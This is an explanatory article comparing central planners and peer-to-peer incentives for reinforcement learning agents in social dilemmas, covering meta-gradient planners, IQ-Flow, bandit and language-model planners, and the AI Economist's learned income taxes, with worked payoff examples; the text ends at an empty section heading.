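# Central Planners versus Peer Incentives for Learning Agents

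## What problem do planners and peer incentives solve, and how do they differ?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off when all do so. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, give the game these payoffs, with the row player's listed first:

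| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, an agent earns 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Against a defector, it earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting therefore always gains an agent 1, but it reduces the other agent's reward by 3, from 3 to 0 if the other agent cooperates and from 4 to 1 if it defects. Welfare, the sum of all agents' returns, falls from 6 to 4 when one agent defects and to 2 when both do. The defector's own reward does not include the other agent's loss of 3. Economists call such an effect an externality, and *LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023) applies the term to learning agents.

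Learning programs fall into the same trap. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) considers AI agents that separate, self-interested owners train for their own purposes and then release into a shared environment. Researchers have tried two remedies. One adds a planner, a single central learner that rewards and penalizes all the agents and is itself scored on the group's welfare. The other lets the agents reward or penalize one another. Both leave the agents selfish but change the rewards their actions earn.

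### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward later. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into probabilities of taking each action. Its return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for slightly less. Policy gradient methods change the numbers inside the policy in small steps in the direction that raises the expected return, which makes actions that tend to precede high returns more likely.

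A Markov game extends this to several agents. Each agent sees part of the world's state and acts, and their joint action determines the next state and each agent's reward. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the smallest interesting case, with one state and one step.

Baumann and colleagues gave each learner a single adjustable number that sets its probability of cooperating. Cooperating always earns 1 less reward than defecting, so raising that probability changes the agent's expected reward at a rate of −1, and the expected policy-gradient update always pushes toward defection. Over 4,000 episodes, two such learners failed to settle on mutual cooperation.

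Incentives enter through one formula, which planners and peers share:

total reward = extrinsic reward + incentives

The extrinsic reward is what the environment gives an agent before any incentives. Suppose an agent receives an incentive *c* for cooperating and nothing for defecting. The rate of −1 becomes *c* − 1, so learning reverses direction when *c* is above 1. If *c* is 1.5, cooperating gives a reward of 4.5 when the other agent cooperates, compared with 4 for defecting. When the other agent defects, the rewards are 1.5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A penalty of 1.5 for defecting would have the same effect.

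### Who chooses the incentives

The two arrangements differ in whose returns the incentives are meant to raise. Baumann and colleagues' planner observes what the players do, adds a positive or negative amount to each one's reward, and learns to maximize the sum of their extrinsic returns. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives that power to the agents. Each agent receives its extrinsic reward plus whatever the others send it, and it learns to send rewards that raise its own extrinsic return, minus a penalty for giving. Neither objective counts the incentives as a gain. If the planner's objective did, the planner could raise its score by handing out rewards while the agents kept defecting.

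In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same payment can serve both goals. A planner has reason to pay for cooperation because it raises welfare from 2 to 6. A peer has reason to pay because its partner's cooperation is worth 3 to it and lowers the partner's own payoff by only 1, so any payment between 1 and 3 leaves both ahead. The goals differ when third parties also benefit. An agent that pays another to clean a shared river bears the whole payment, but everyone who uses the river gains. The planner's objective includes the gains to other users, which the peer's objective omits.

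A planner needs far more information and control than peers do. Hua and colleagues' planner observes the full state of the world and every agent's action, and it can alter every agent's reward. Peers don't need that much, but they do need a channel for sending rewards and a way to observe or estimate how the others behave and learn. Yang and colleagues (2022) object that the peer approach assumes somebody will equip agents to give incentives, which perhaps no owner will do. Recipients have little control over incentives under either approach. In the 2020 peer design, an agent cannot reject an incentive, and a planner's incentive becomes part of the reward an agent learns from.

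Both ideas have precedents in economics. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou observed that self-interest misallocates resources where private and social returns diverge. He proposed that the state remove the divergence with "bounties and taxes" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *pigouvian taxes and bounties*, 2017). In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would reach the best outcome themselves. For instance, a farmer might pay a neighboring cattle-raiser to keep a smaller herd.

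### Who pays for them

Studies differ on where incentives come from. Under the simplest rule, the planner adds to the agents' rewards without taking from anyone. If two cooperators each earn 3 from the game and the planner gives each of them another 1.5, each ends up with 4.5. Baumann and colleagues allow this by default. They cap each incentive at 3 and subtract a small penalty from the planner's objective, which discourages waste but takes nothing from the agents.

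Another rule deducts each reward from the giver's own. If each player gives the other 1.5 for cooperating, the transfers cancel and both end with 3. Yang and colleagues (2020) applied this rule to some of their comparison agents. Their main method never deducts what an agent gives from the reward that trains its ordinary behavior. It penalizes the total given only in the objective that trains the agent's incentives, with a weight of 1 in one environment, 0.0001 in another and zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore lost nothing by giving, which weakens that experiment as evidence that selfish agents would keep giving if it reduced their own reward.

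The remaining rule moves reward between agents. Such incentives are revenue-neutral when they sum to zero, leaving the total reward unchanged. Suppose a planner takes 1.5 from a lone defector, gives it to the lone cooperator, and does nothing when both act alike. The defector ends with 2.5 and the cooperator with 1.5. An agent now earns more by cooperating, whether the other agent cooperates (3 instead of 2.5) or defects (1.5 instead of 1), and once both cooperate, no reward is transferred. Any transfer above 1 makes cooperating the better choice in both cases.

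Baumann and colleagues also run a revenue-neutral version of their planner. Hua and colleagues' planner taxes a percentage of each agent's reward and distributes allowances from the pooled receipts, and its training penalizes any gap between the taxes collected and the allowances distributed. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulates an economy that returns all tax revenue to the agents in equal shares, so their total income is the same before and after tax.

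### Why not pay everyone the average?

One simple solution is to give every agent the group's average reward. This removes the incentive to defect in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. The average is 3 if both agents cooperate, 2 if one defects and 1 if both defect, so each defection lowers the defector's own reward by 1.

The shortcut fails when agents share income but bear the effort privately. Suppose a worker can make something worth 10 coins, and the effort feels as bad as losing 3 coins. Working alone, it makes the thing. In a group of four that splits all income equally, it receives only 2.5 coins for the same effort, so it stops, and the others have the same reason to stop. Yang and colleagues (2022) reject average pay for this reason, noting that uniform redistribution of income leads to low productivity. Zheng and colleagues saw the tendency emerge in their simulation without programming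 it in. As tax rates rose, incomes became more equal and agents produced less. The economy with no taxes always had the highest output and the lowest equality.

Pooling all rewards and effort would align each agent's incentives with the group's, but a learning problem would remain. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) note in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* that naively optimizing group reward is ineffective because of the "lazy agent" problem, in which an agent learns to do little while its teammates' work earns the shared reward. In a large group, one agent's contribution is a small part of that reward, and the learner has trouble separating it from the effects of everyone else's actions.

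Baumann and colleagues point out that a planner with no limit on its incentives could always give each agent extra reward equal to the sum of the others' rewards, which would make everyone's interests identical. That avoids the dilution caused by averaging rewards, but every agent would still be learning from the group's total, and with ten agents the planner would have to create new reward equal to nine times the group's welfare. Yang and colleagues (2020) also observe that self-interested owners may decline to train their agents on a common reward. These problems motivate incentives that reward particular actions and leave the rest of an agent's reward unchanged.

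### Three test environments

Three simulated environments recur in this research, and Yang and colleagues (2022) use all of them.

In **Escape Room** (Yang et al., 2020), agents can stand at a starting point, a lever or a door, and the door opens only when a set number of them pull the lever. An agent that reaches the open door receives a reward of +10, and the episode ends. An agent pulls the lever by moving to it, which gives a reward of −1. With two agents and one required puller, the best total reward is 9, because one agent loses 1 and the other gains 10. With three agents and two required pullers, the best total is 8.

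A selfish agent has no reason to be the puller. Ordinary policy-gradient learners either stayed at the start or headed for the closed door, and their combined return was negative. Pulling leaves an agent better off than staying put only if it receives an incentive at least slightly above 1, and worse off if the incentive is below 1.

Scores in this game depend on whether payments are deducted. With five agents and two pullers, three agents exit and the game yields 30 − 2 = 28. Yang and colleagues (2022) subtract the planner's spending, a little over 2, and so give the best possible score as about 26. The totals of 9 and 8 in the 2020 paper do not deduct payments, so the two sets of scores do not measure quite the same thing.

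**Cleanup** is larger and closer to a video game. In the original version, by Hughes and colleagues, five agents move around a grid and receive +1 for each apple they collect. The apples grow in a field fed by water from elsewhere on the grid, which steadily fills with waste. Waste slows the apples' growth and, above a certain level, stops it. Each episode starts just past that level, so some agents have to clean before any apples grow. Cleaning earns no reward, so each agent does better collecting apples while others clean, but if they all go to the apple field, nobody gets any reward.

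This is harder to verify than in a payoff table, because "cooperate" and "defect" are now long sequences of moves. Hughes and colleagues tested it by training some agents that could not clean, and so had to free-ride, and others that received a small group reward to encourage cleaning. They then compared the payoffs for different mixes of the two. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) still uses the environment and makes a similar check, comparing agents that clean and eat with agents that only eat. Agents that clean lose harvesting time, partly because they have to travel from the orchard to the river.

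Versions of Cleanup differ in ways that matter for comparing incentives. The original lets agents fine one another with a beam, which is a crude peer penalty. Yang and colleagues (2020) disabled the equivalent beam and shrank the game to two agents on maps of 7×7 and 10×10 squares, with episodes of 50 steps. They also fixed the direction agents face, so agents can't clean the river while standing among the apples.

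Zheng and colleagues built **Gather-Trade-Build**, a small economy, to study taxation. Four or ten agents walk around a grid collecting wood and stone, which they can also buy and sell in an auction at prices of up to 10 coins. A house takes one unit of each and earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. Each move or act of gathering adds 0.21 to an agent's labor, each trade adds 0.05, and each house built adds 2.1. An agent's utility rises with its coins, at a diminishing rate, and falls with its accumulated labor. Because skills are unequal, the less skilled agents specialize in gathering and selling materials, and the most skilled specialize in buying them and building.

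An episode covers ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, a planner sets the tax rates for seven income brackets, from 0% to 100%, and at the end of the year the agents receive equal shares of the revenue. The planner can see what each agent owns but not how skilled it is. Zheng and colleagues define welfare in two ways instead of simply summing returns. One is the agents' average utility with more weight on the poor. The other is productivity (total coins) multiplied by equality (1 when all hold the same amount, 0 when one agent holds everything).

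Gather-Trade-Build also poses a different problem from Escape Room and Cleanup. Yang and colleagues (2022) note that nobody has shown it to be a social dilemma in the strict sense, and that its agents can earn something under any tax rate. The planner therefore always gets some signal about how its taxes are working. In the other two environments, incentives too small to change behavior can leave the agents with no positive reward and the planner with nothing to learn from.

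## How does a planner learn which actions to reward or penalize?

An incentive changes an agent's behavior only after the agent has learned from it. Suppose a planner pays an agent 1.5 for cooperating in one episode of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent chose its action using the policy it already had, so the payment doesn't affect welfare in that episode. It makes the agent slightly more likely to cooperate next time, and welfare rises noticeably only after the agent has updated its policy many times in this way.

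Ordinary reinforcement learning can't handle this delay because it credits an action only with the rewards that follow it in the same episode. When a planner trained this way gives an incentive, it sees no effect on welfare in that episode. Yang and colleagues (2022) argue that it could learn only if an incentive from an earlier episode changed the agents' behavior and the planner happened to repeat that incentive in the episode when the benefit arrived.

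### Looking one learning step ahead

Baumann and colleagues have the planner predict how the agents' next update will change welfare, and adjust its incentives to improve the prediction. Let θᵢ be the number that sets agent *i*'s probability of cooperating, pᵢ:

pᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / (1 + exp(θᵢ))

Let Vᵢ be the agent's expected extrinsic reward, Iᵢ its expected incentive, and W = V₁ + V₂ the welfare of the pair. Each agent takes a small step, scaled by a step size η, in the direction that raises its total reward:

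Δθᵢ = η × ∂(Vᵢ + Iᵢ)/∂θᵢ

Welfare depends on how the agents behave and not directly on what the planner pays, so the derivative of W with respect to any incentive is zero. This is the delay in mathematical form. The planner therefore maximizes welfare as it will stand after the agents' update, which for small steps is approximately

W + Δθ₁ × ∂W/∂θ₁ + Δθ₂ × ∂W/∂θ₂

The incentives affect this expression through Δθ₁ and Δθ₂. For each agent, the planner multiplies an incentive's effect on the agent's learning update by that update's effect on welfare. It then raises the incentives for which the product is positive.

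Suppose both agents cooperate 25% of the time, as they did at the start of the experiments. When an agent becomes more likely to cooperate, its own expected reward changes at a rate of −1 and the other agent's at a rate of +3, so welfare changes at a rate of 2. A change in θᵢ moves pᵢ at a rate of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The welfare gradient for each agent is therefore 0.1875 × 2 = 0.375. If the planner pays *c* for each act of cooperation, the agent's own gradient is 0.1875 × (*c* − 1), which is negative until *c* exceeds 1. With a step size of 0.01, the planner's predictions are:

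| Payment *c* for cooperating | Change in each agent's θ | Predicted change in welfare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.0019 | −0.0014 |
| 0.5 | −0.0009 | −0.0007 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | +0.0009 | +0.0007 |
| 3 | +0.0038 | +0.0028 |

Predicted welfare rises with *c* even when *c* is below 1 and the agents are still learning to defect, because a payment of 0.5, for example, slows that learning. The planner can therefore determine whether to raise or lower an incentive before the incentive is large enough to make the agents learn to cooperate instead.

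The planner's objective includes a small penalty on incentives, which treats fines and rewards the same. When agents cooperate 25% of the time, a reward of 1.5 for cooperation averages 0.375 per agent, while a fine of 1.5 for defection averages 1.125. At 99% cooperation, the reward averages 1.485 and the fine 0.015. The planner accordingly began by rewarding cooperation and later switched to penalizing defection, and the total size of its incentives per episode fell toward zero as defection became rare.

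### When does cooperation outlast the planner?

Baumann and colleagues tested this rule on the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt, with ten runs of 4,000 episodes in each. In all three games, each agent gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. In Chicken, a lone defector gets 3.5 and a lone cooperator 2, so each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other. In Stag Hunt, a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator 0, so each agent does best by matching the other. The table shows the average probability that both agents cooperate at the end of training.

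| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Planner active | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| After 4,000 more episodes without the planner | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Revenue-neutral planner | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Planner estimating values from play | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner raised welfare from 2.02 to 5.98, out of a possible 6. It had less room to raise welfare in Chicken, where agents already reached 5.44 without it because usually only one of them defected. The method also worked in a Prisoner's Dilemma with ten agents.

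Whether the agents kept cooperating after the planner was removed depended on the game. In Stag Hunt, if the partner cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 2*q* − 1 more than defecting. At the initial 25% this is −0.5, so agents without a planner learn to defect. Above 50% it is positive, so once the planner had brought both agents past that point, each did better by cooperating even without the planner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is worth 1 less than defecting whatever the partner does, so the agents went back to defecting. In Chicken, cooperating is better than defecting only while the partner cooperates less than two-thirds of the time. One or both agents drifted back toward defection, and the outcome varied widely between runs.

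Revenue-neutrality hurt results most in Stag Hunt, where the average of 69.2% and its spread are consistent with seven successful runs and three failed ones. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the most effective intervention in this game is to make mutual cooperation more attractive and mutual defection less so, which a planner cannot do by moving reward between two agents who act alike. But a transfer of more than 1 from a lone defector to a lone cooperator would make cooperation the better choice whatever the other agent does. The failed runs therefore show that the planner has difficulty learning a transfer that would work.

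The last row of the table is the most worrying for larger problems because the planner had to estimate its gradients from sampled play, as it would in any complex environment. In the other rows, it calculated them exactly from the payoffs. With estimated gradients, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell to 61.3%, and the average incentive per round rose from 0.77 to 3.31.

The rule also requires access to each agent's internal parameters. Baumann and colleagues propose inferring these from the agents' actions but leave testing that idea to future work.

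### Learning from what the agents do next

Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, moved from payoff tables to a coin-collecting game, with 250,000 episodes per run instead of 4,000. Yang and colleagues (2022) ran into numerical instabilities when they extended the one-step rule to Escape Room, the game in which some agents must pull a lever so that others can leave. Their alternative, MetaGrad, measures the agents' response instead of predicting it. It uses a meta-gradient, the gradient of an outer objective taken through the agents' learning updates, and works as follows:

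1. The agents play an episode. A neural network, the incentive function, sets the incentives based on the state of the world and everyone's actions.
2. Each agent updates its policy using its total reward. The planner runs a copy of this update that records how the result depends on the incentive function's parameters.
3. The updated agents play a new episode.
4. The planner measures welfare in the new episode and works backward. It calculates how welfare depends on the agents' new policies, and how those policies depended on the incentives. It then adjusts the incentive function to raise welfare, net of the cost of incentives.
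5. The new episode becomes the training data for the agents' next update, and the cycle repeats.

The fourth step multiplies the same two quantities as Baumann and colleagues' rule: the effect of incentives on learning and the effect of learning on welfare. But MetaGrad evaluates the incentives using fresh play from the updated agents, and it limits how much the incentive function can change in one update. In all the experiments it looked only one agent update ahead, so the method doesn't directly account for effects that take longer to appear.

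In Escape Room, MetaGrad reached the best possible score after subtracting incentives, which was about 26 with five agents and two required pullers, and about 40 with ten agents and five required pullers. In a two-agent version, the planner learned to give the puller an incentive of slightly more than 1 and eventually gave the other agent nothing.

An ordinary reinforcement learning planner failed in seven of eight runs of the same game. Yang and colleagues tried letting it choose incentives from a continuous range and from three different fixed menus. The one successful run used the random seed on which they had tuned the settings, which fits their account of learning by luck.

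With MetaGrad in the two-agent version of Cleanup on the 7×7 map, one agent received incentives to clean while the other collected apples, and welfare was high. Under the ordinary planner, both agents occasionally cleaned but immediately competed for any apples that appeared.

These results depend on a planner that can read every agent's parameters and gradients, which separate owners may be unwilling to share. Yang and colleagues suggest that the planner could instead train models to imitate the agents and differentiate through those models. Any errors in the imitations would carry over into the incentives.

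### Changing the game without tracking the learners

*IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023) removed the need for that access. Its planner changes the rewards until the action that is best for the group is also best for each agent. It relies on the agents to find that action, without trying to work out how they learn.

The planner stores past play and uses it to estimate the long-run value of each action an agent could take, given what the others did. It estimates this value separately for the whole group, for the agent with incentives, and for the agent without them. It uses offline implicit Q-learning, which approximates the value of good behavior from recorded play alone, so the planner never has to control the agents.

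For each recorded situation, the planner compares the best action for the group with the best action for the agent under the current incentives. If they differ, it treats the group's best action as the correct answer and adjusts the incentives to make that action more valuable to the agent. If they match, it leaves that incentive alone. An additional loss term discourages it from giving incentives to agents whose own interests already favor the cooperative action. IQ-Flow still uses a meta-gradient, but computes it through the planner's own value estimates rather than the agents' updates.

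In Escape Room, IQ-Flow reached the best possible scores of 28 and 45, before subtracting incentives. Guresti and colleagues could not reproduce MetaGrad's success with ten agents, and their implementation did about as badly as using no planner. In two-agent Cleanup, IQ-Flow in its good runs matched the performance of agents trained on a shared reward. MetaGrad came close but rewarded the apple collector unnecessarily.

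IQ-Flow's planner must see all the agents' actions and the extrinsic reward each one receives, which may be as private as an agent's parameters. Because the planner does not track the agents' learning, its incentives can also stop suiting their current behavior. In Cleanup, results varied widely late in training, and the experimenters stabilized them by resetting the agents every 1,000 episodes, which a planner could not do to agents that belong to other people.

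However, the planner could learn the incentives in a simulation first. When Guresti and colleagues froze a trained incentive function and gave it to new agents, they learned faster and scored higher than agents that shared a common reward.

*Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) also avoids using the agents' individual updates. Its penalty-based method gave the planner a higher score than the meta-gradient approach in a two-player zero-sum game. The comparison is limited because players in a zero-sum game have no shared gains to protect.

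### Could trial and error work as well?

The planner can also handle the delay by setting an incentive, waiting for the agents to adapt, measuring welfare and then trying another incentive. *Large Legislative Models* (Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues, 2024) compared several such planners in Cleanup, Harvest and a variant of Escape Room. In Harvest, agents tend to overpick a shared supply of apples. Three of the planners were bandit algorithms, which try different settings, track how well each performs and gradually favor the best. All three outperformed MetaGrad in every environment.

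Two language models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, also served as the planner. The prompt described the problem and listed the incentives tried so far with their results, and the model proposed the next incentive. The language models needed fewer evaluations than any other method, with little loss in final performance. Both are small models from 2024 and are much less capable than those available now.

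These comparisons favor planners that wait for agents to adapt to each incentive before evaluating it, because Gasztowtt and colleagues counted only the evaluation episodes and left out those in which the agents adapted. Adaptation takes only computing time in a simulation, but real people or firms would have to live with each bad incentive until its effects became clear.

In another test, they prevented MetaGrad from observing the Escape Room, so it set one fixed incentive per action, yet it performed as well as before. This benchmark is therefore a good test of whether a planner can find the right incentives, but not of whether it can adapt them to changing circumstances.

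*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) studies a planner that offers agents contracts, which promise non-negative payments for particular outcomes. The planner tries to maximize welfare while paying as little as possible. To examine the move from simulation to use, the researchers trained it with access to the agents' learning problem, then tested it on agents whose workings it could not see.

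The test was the Coin Game, in which two agents collect colored coins and each earns five times as much from a coin of its own color as from one of the other's. Welfare is highest when each leaves the other's coins alone. The learned contracts achieved much higher welfare than a simpler hand-written scheme that spent the same amount.

A planner that gives as little reward as possible can leave cooperation fragile. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could give each agent an extra 1.1 only when both cooperate. Cooperating with a cooperator would then earn 4.1, compared with 4 for defecting, but cooperating with a defector would still earn 0, compared with 1 for defecting. This would turn the game into a Stag Hunt, in which two agents that start out defecting have no reason to switch. If the planner instead gave 1.1 for any act of cooperation, each agent would earn more by cooperating, whatever the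 other did.

### Planners that infer hidden traits

The methods of 2018 to 2023 were shown to work on small games, mostly with similar agents. Real participants differ in skills and preferences that a planner can't observe. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SWM-AP, a planner that infers these traits from behavior.

SWM-AP learns a model of the whole group that predicts what will happen next and how much welfare will result, given the planner's decision and the agents' traits. The system isn't given the traits, so one network infers them from complete records of past episodes. This network trains jointly with the model to make the predictions more accurate. A live episode has no complete record yet, so a second network learns to estimate the same traits from what has happened so far. The planner trains on simulated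 episodes as well as real ones, which reduces the number of experiments on the actual group.

Traits matter in one of the test tasks, where four agents on a grid each produce one type of resource but can store only another type. An agent earns nothing from storage unless a teammate produces the type it can store, and larger teams cost more to maintain. Every ten steps, the planner regroups the agents without being told their types. If it works out the types, it can put compatible agents together.

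In this task and one about choosing sites for facilities, SWM-AP needed the fewest training steps to match the final score of an ordinary reinforcement learning planner, and it ended with the highest score of all the methods tested. Zhang and colleagues ran a third test on taxes in Gather-Trade-Build, the simulated economy, where the agents kept learning throughout.

The first two tasks differ from rewarding agents for cooperation because the planner chose sites or teams instead of rewarding particular actions. In the facility task, the agents also followed fixed rules. The method's mathematical justification also assumes that an agent with given traits always responds to the planner in the same way, which isn't true of an agent that is still learning. Zhang and colleagues add that the method may not scale to very large groups and that the inferred traits can be hard to interpret.

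### From a neural planner to a readable rule

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) trained a planner for 50 simulated individuals connected in a network. Each individual is the center of a resource pool that it shares with its neighbors. Cooperators contribute to their own pool and their neighbors' pools, and these contributions grow by up to 50%. The planner then decides how to divide each pool among its members. Individuals with too few resources cannot contribute.

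A simple rule that divided each pool equally gave individuals no reason to contribute, and cooperation collapsed to nearly zero. Dividing each pool in proportion to contributions kept cooperation at about 50%, but defectors received nothing and soon became too poor to cooperate even if they changed their minds. Under this rule, the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one individual has everything), reached about 0.65. On networks with a few highly connected individuals, the learned planner raised cooperation to nearly 100% with a Gini of about 0.3.

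This planner used ordinary reinforcement learning, which had failed in Escape Room. But here the individuals change their behavior at every step by imitating neighbors who are doing better, and an episode lasts 200 steps, so much of the effect of a good decision appears before the episode ends.

Even so, the planner needed help to start. Its early decisions drove cooperation down, and once cooperation collapsed, the planner had little to learn from. Without guidance, none of eight training runs reached 90% cooperation, and the average was 5%. Seven of eight succeeded when the planner began by imitating three hand-written rules: the equal split, the proportional split, and a blend of the two that depended on how much the pool held. Without the blended rule, none succeeded, so much of the planner's success depended on a rule that people had already designed.

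Oin and colleagues then approximated the trained network with a simple formula that mixes three rules for dividing each pool: split it equally, divide it in proportion to contributions, or give it to the individual at the center. The weight on each rule depends on how rich the neighborhood is and how many neighbors the central individual has. Individuals with few neighbors sometimes keep more of their own pool, which protects them from becoming too poor to contribute. The formula divides pools around individuals with a moderate number of neighbors mostly by contribution, and it splits pools around the best-connected individuals more equally when resources are plentiful.

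The formula was more robust than the neural planner it came from. On newly generated networks, over 20,000 steps instead of 200, the neural planner's results deteriorated on two of the four network types. The formula kept cooperation high on all four, with inequality about as low as if everyone cooperated and shared each pool equally. Another advantage is that people can inspect the formula before they agree to live under it. However, the simulated individuals only imitated their neighbors and did not look for ways to game the formula.

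### Planners with mathematical guarantees

Other recent work proves what a planner can achieve, usually by simplifying how agents interact or respond. Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, give a method that provably settles at a point where no small change in the payments improves the planner's objective, although a better solution may exist. Each agent's rewards and circumstances must be independent of what the others do, which excludes the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) makes a similar assumption in a setting where the planner has to learn the agents' costs. This assumption suits problems such as energy use, where each household's costs depend on its own schedule.

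*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) lets agents affect one another but restricts the game to a linear-quadratic form. After each season of play, the planner uses noisy observations to choose the next season's incentives. The paper assumes that agents reach an equilibrium within each season, so the planner never has to respond to agents that are still learning.

A planner can also use payments to learn what agents want. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if an agent defects when offered 0.9 for cooperating but cooperates when offered 1.1, the planner can infer that defecting is worth about 1 more to the agent than cooperating. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) extends this idea to any "no-regret" learners, which in the long run do at least about as well as if they had always picked the best single action in hindsight. Most earlier work on steering such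 agents assumed that the planner already knew their preferences.

Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, combine this kind of learning with steering. Their planner observes only the outcomes of play, offers nonnegative payments, and recommends actions. It guides the agents toward its preferred equilibrium while its average payment per round shrinks toward zero. The guaranteed rate is slow, since halving the bound on average payments takes roughly 256 times as many rounds. The proof also assumes that agents learn separately in each "context" the planner announces and resume where they left off when a context is repeated.

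The planner can phase out payments in this design because it steers agents to an outcome that none of them wants to leave. This works in Stag Hunt, one of the games in Yorulmaz and Başar's experiments, but it can't sustain cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent always gains by ignoring a recommendation to cooperate. Baumann and colleagues' planner could nearly stop spending in that game because it could threaten fines, which it rarely had to impose once the agents cooperated.

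## How do learned income taxes work, and how much do they gain?

An income-tax planner has much less freedom than the planners described so far, which could reward one agent for pulling a lever and give another nothing. Zheng and colleagues' planner, the AI Economist, works in Gather-Trade-Build, their simulated economy of gatherers and builders. It can only set marginal tax rates for seven income brackets, with the same rates for every agent, and return the revenue in equal shares. Because it can't observe skills, it can't distinguish a skilled agent that works little from an unskilled one that works hard.

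Rates come in steps of 5 percentage points, which gives 21 options per bracket and about 1.8 billion possible schedules.

### A worked example

A marginal rate applies only to the part of an agent's income that falls inside the bracket. Suppose the rates are 10% on the first 40 coins, 30% on income between 40 and 100, and 50% above that. An agent that earns 240 pays 4 coins on the first 40, 18 on the next 60 and 70 on the last 140. With three other agents in the economy, the year ends like this:

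| Income | Tax | Equal share of revenue | Final income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 2 | 30 | 48 |
| 40 | 4 | 30 | 66 |
| 100 | 22 | 30 | 108 |
| 240 | 92 | 30 | 178 |

The total is 400 coins before and after. Equality rises from 0.40 to 0.64 on Zheng and colleagues' 0-to-1 measure, so their score of equality times productivity rises from 160 to 256.

That calculation assumes nobody works less. But the top earner now pays half of each coin above 100 in tax and gets back only a quarter of that tax as its share of the revenue. If it decides the extra effort isn't worthwhile and stops at 100, revenue falls from 120 to 50, and the poorest agent ends with 30.5 coins instead of 48. The score is then 186, better than with no tax but far below 256. The planner has to find rates that make incomes more equal without losing too much output.

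A Pigovian tax improves incentives by charging agents for harm they do to others, whereas an income tax usually weakens the incentive to work, and much of its benefit comes from moving money to those who have less. Zheng and colleagues' other measure, which they call utilitarian, weights each agent's utility by the inverse of its income. In the example, a gain to the agent earning 20 counts 12 times as much as the same gain to the agent earning 240, so an 8% rise in this kind of welfare does not mean that output rose 8%.

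### The Saez formula

The main benchmark is a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. Consider a slightly higher tax rate on a narrow band of incomes around *z*. Everyone who earns more than *z* pays a little more, and the planner can share out the proceeds. But people inside the band now have less reason to earn, so some revenue disappears. The best rate is the one at which these two effects balance:

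τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z) × e(z))

G(z) is the value the planner places on an extra coin for people earning above *z*, relative to a population average of 1. a(z) measures the income inside the band relative to the number of people above it. The elasticity, e(z), is the percentage by which income rises when people keep 1% more of each coin they earn.

The planner should tax people less when they are more sensitive to taxes. For example, if G is 0.4 and a is 1, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 41%, while an elasticity of 3 gives 17%.

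A planner can calculate G and a from observed incomes, but it has to estimate the elasticity. The formula also assumes that each person makes a single decision about how much to work, and that nobody's decision affects anyone else's income.

### Why the workers learn before the planner

The AI Economist trains its workers and its planner with ordinary reinforcement learning. Each makes learning harder for the other, because new tax rates change what the workers gain from each action, and changes in the workers' behavior affect the score a given tax schedule receives. Zheng and colleagues therefore staged the training so that the workers learned first.

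Workers began training in an economy without taxes, where the utility penalty for labor started low and gradually rose. At the full penalty, 100 random moves reduce a worker's utility by 21. Earning 10 coins from a first house adds only about 7.6, and the labor of building it subtracts 2.1. A new worker that faced the full penalty from the start would mostly lose utility, and it could learn to do nothing before it discovered how to earn.

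Zheng and colleagues then introduced taxes. They capped the rate at 10% at first and raised the cap over 27 million steps, because a planner experimenting with rates near 100% could also teach the workers to give up. They kept the tax rates close to random during this period by using entropy regularization, which adds a bonus for randomness to the planner's objective, and they reduced the bonus over the first 50 million steps.

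The workers learned from the random taxes to respond to whatever rates they saw, so a new schedule could change their behavior within the same episode, before any further learning. This helps explain why ordinary reinforcement learning could work here when it had failed in Escape Room, where incentives took effect only after many learning updates.

Welfare fell while the random taxes were being phased in and began to recover after about 30 million of roughly a billion steps. When the researchers reduced the randomness too quickly, the planner failed to improve because workers that had not yet learned to respond sensibly to taxes gave it misleading feedback about which schedules were good.

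### Gains over the standard schedules

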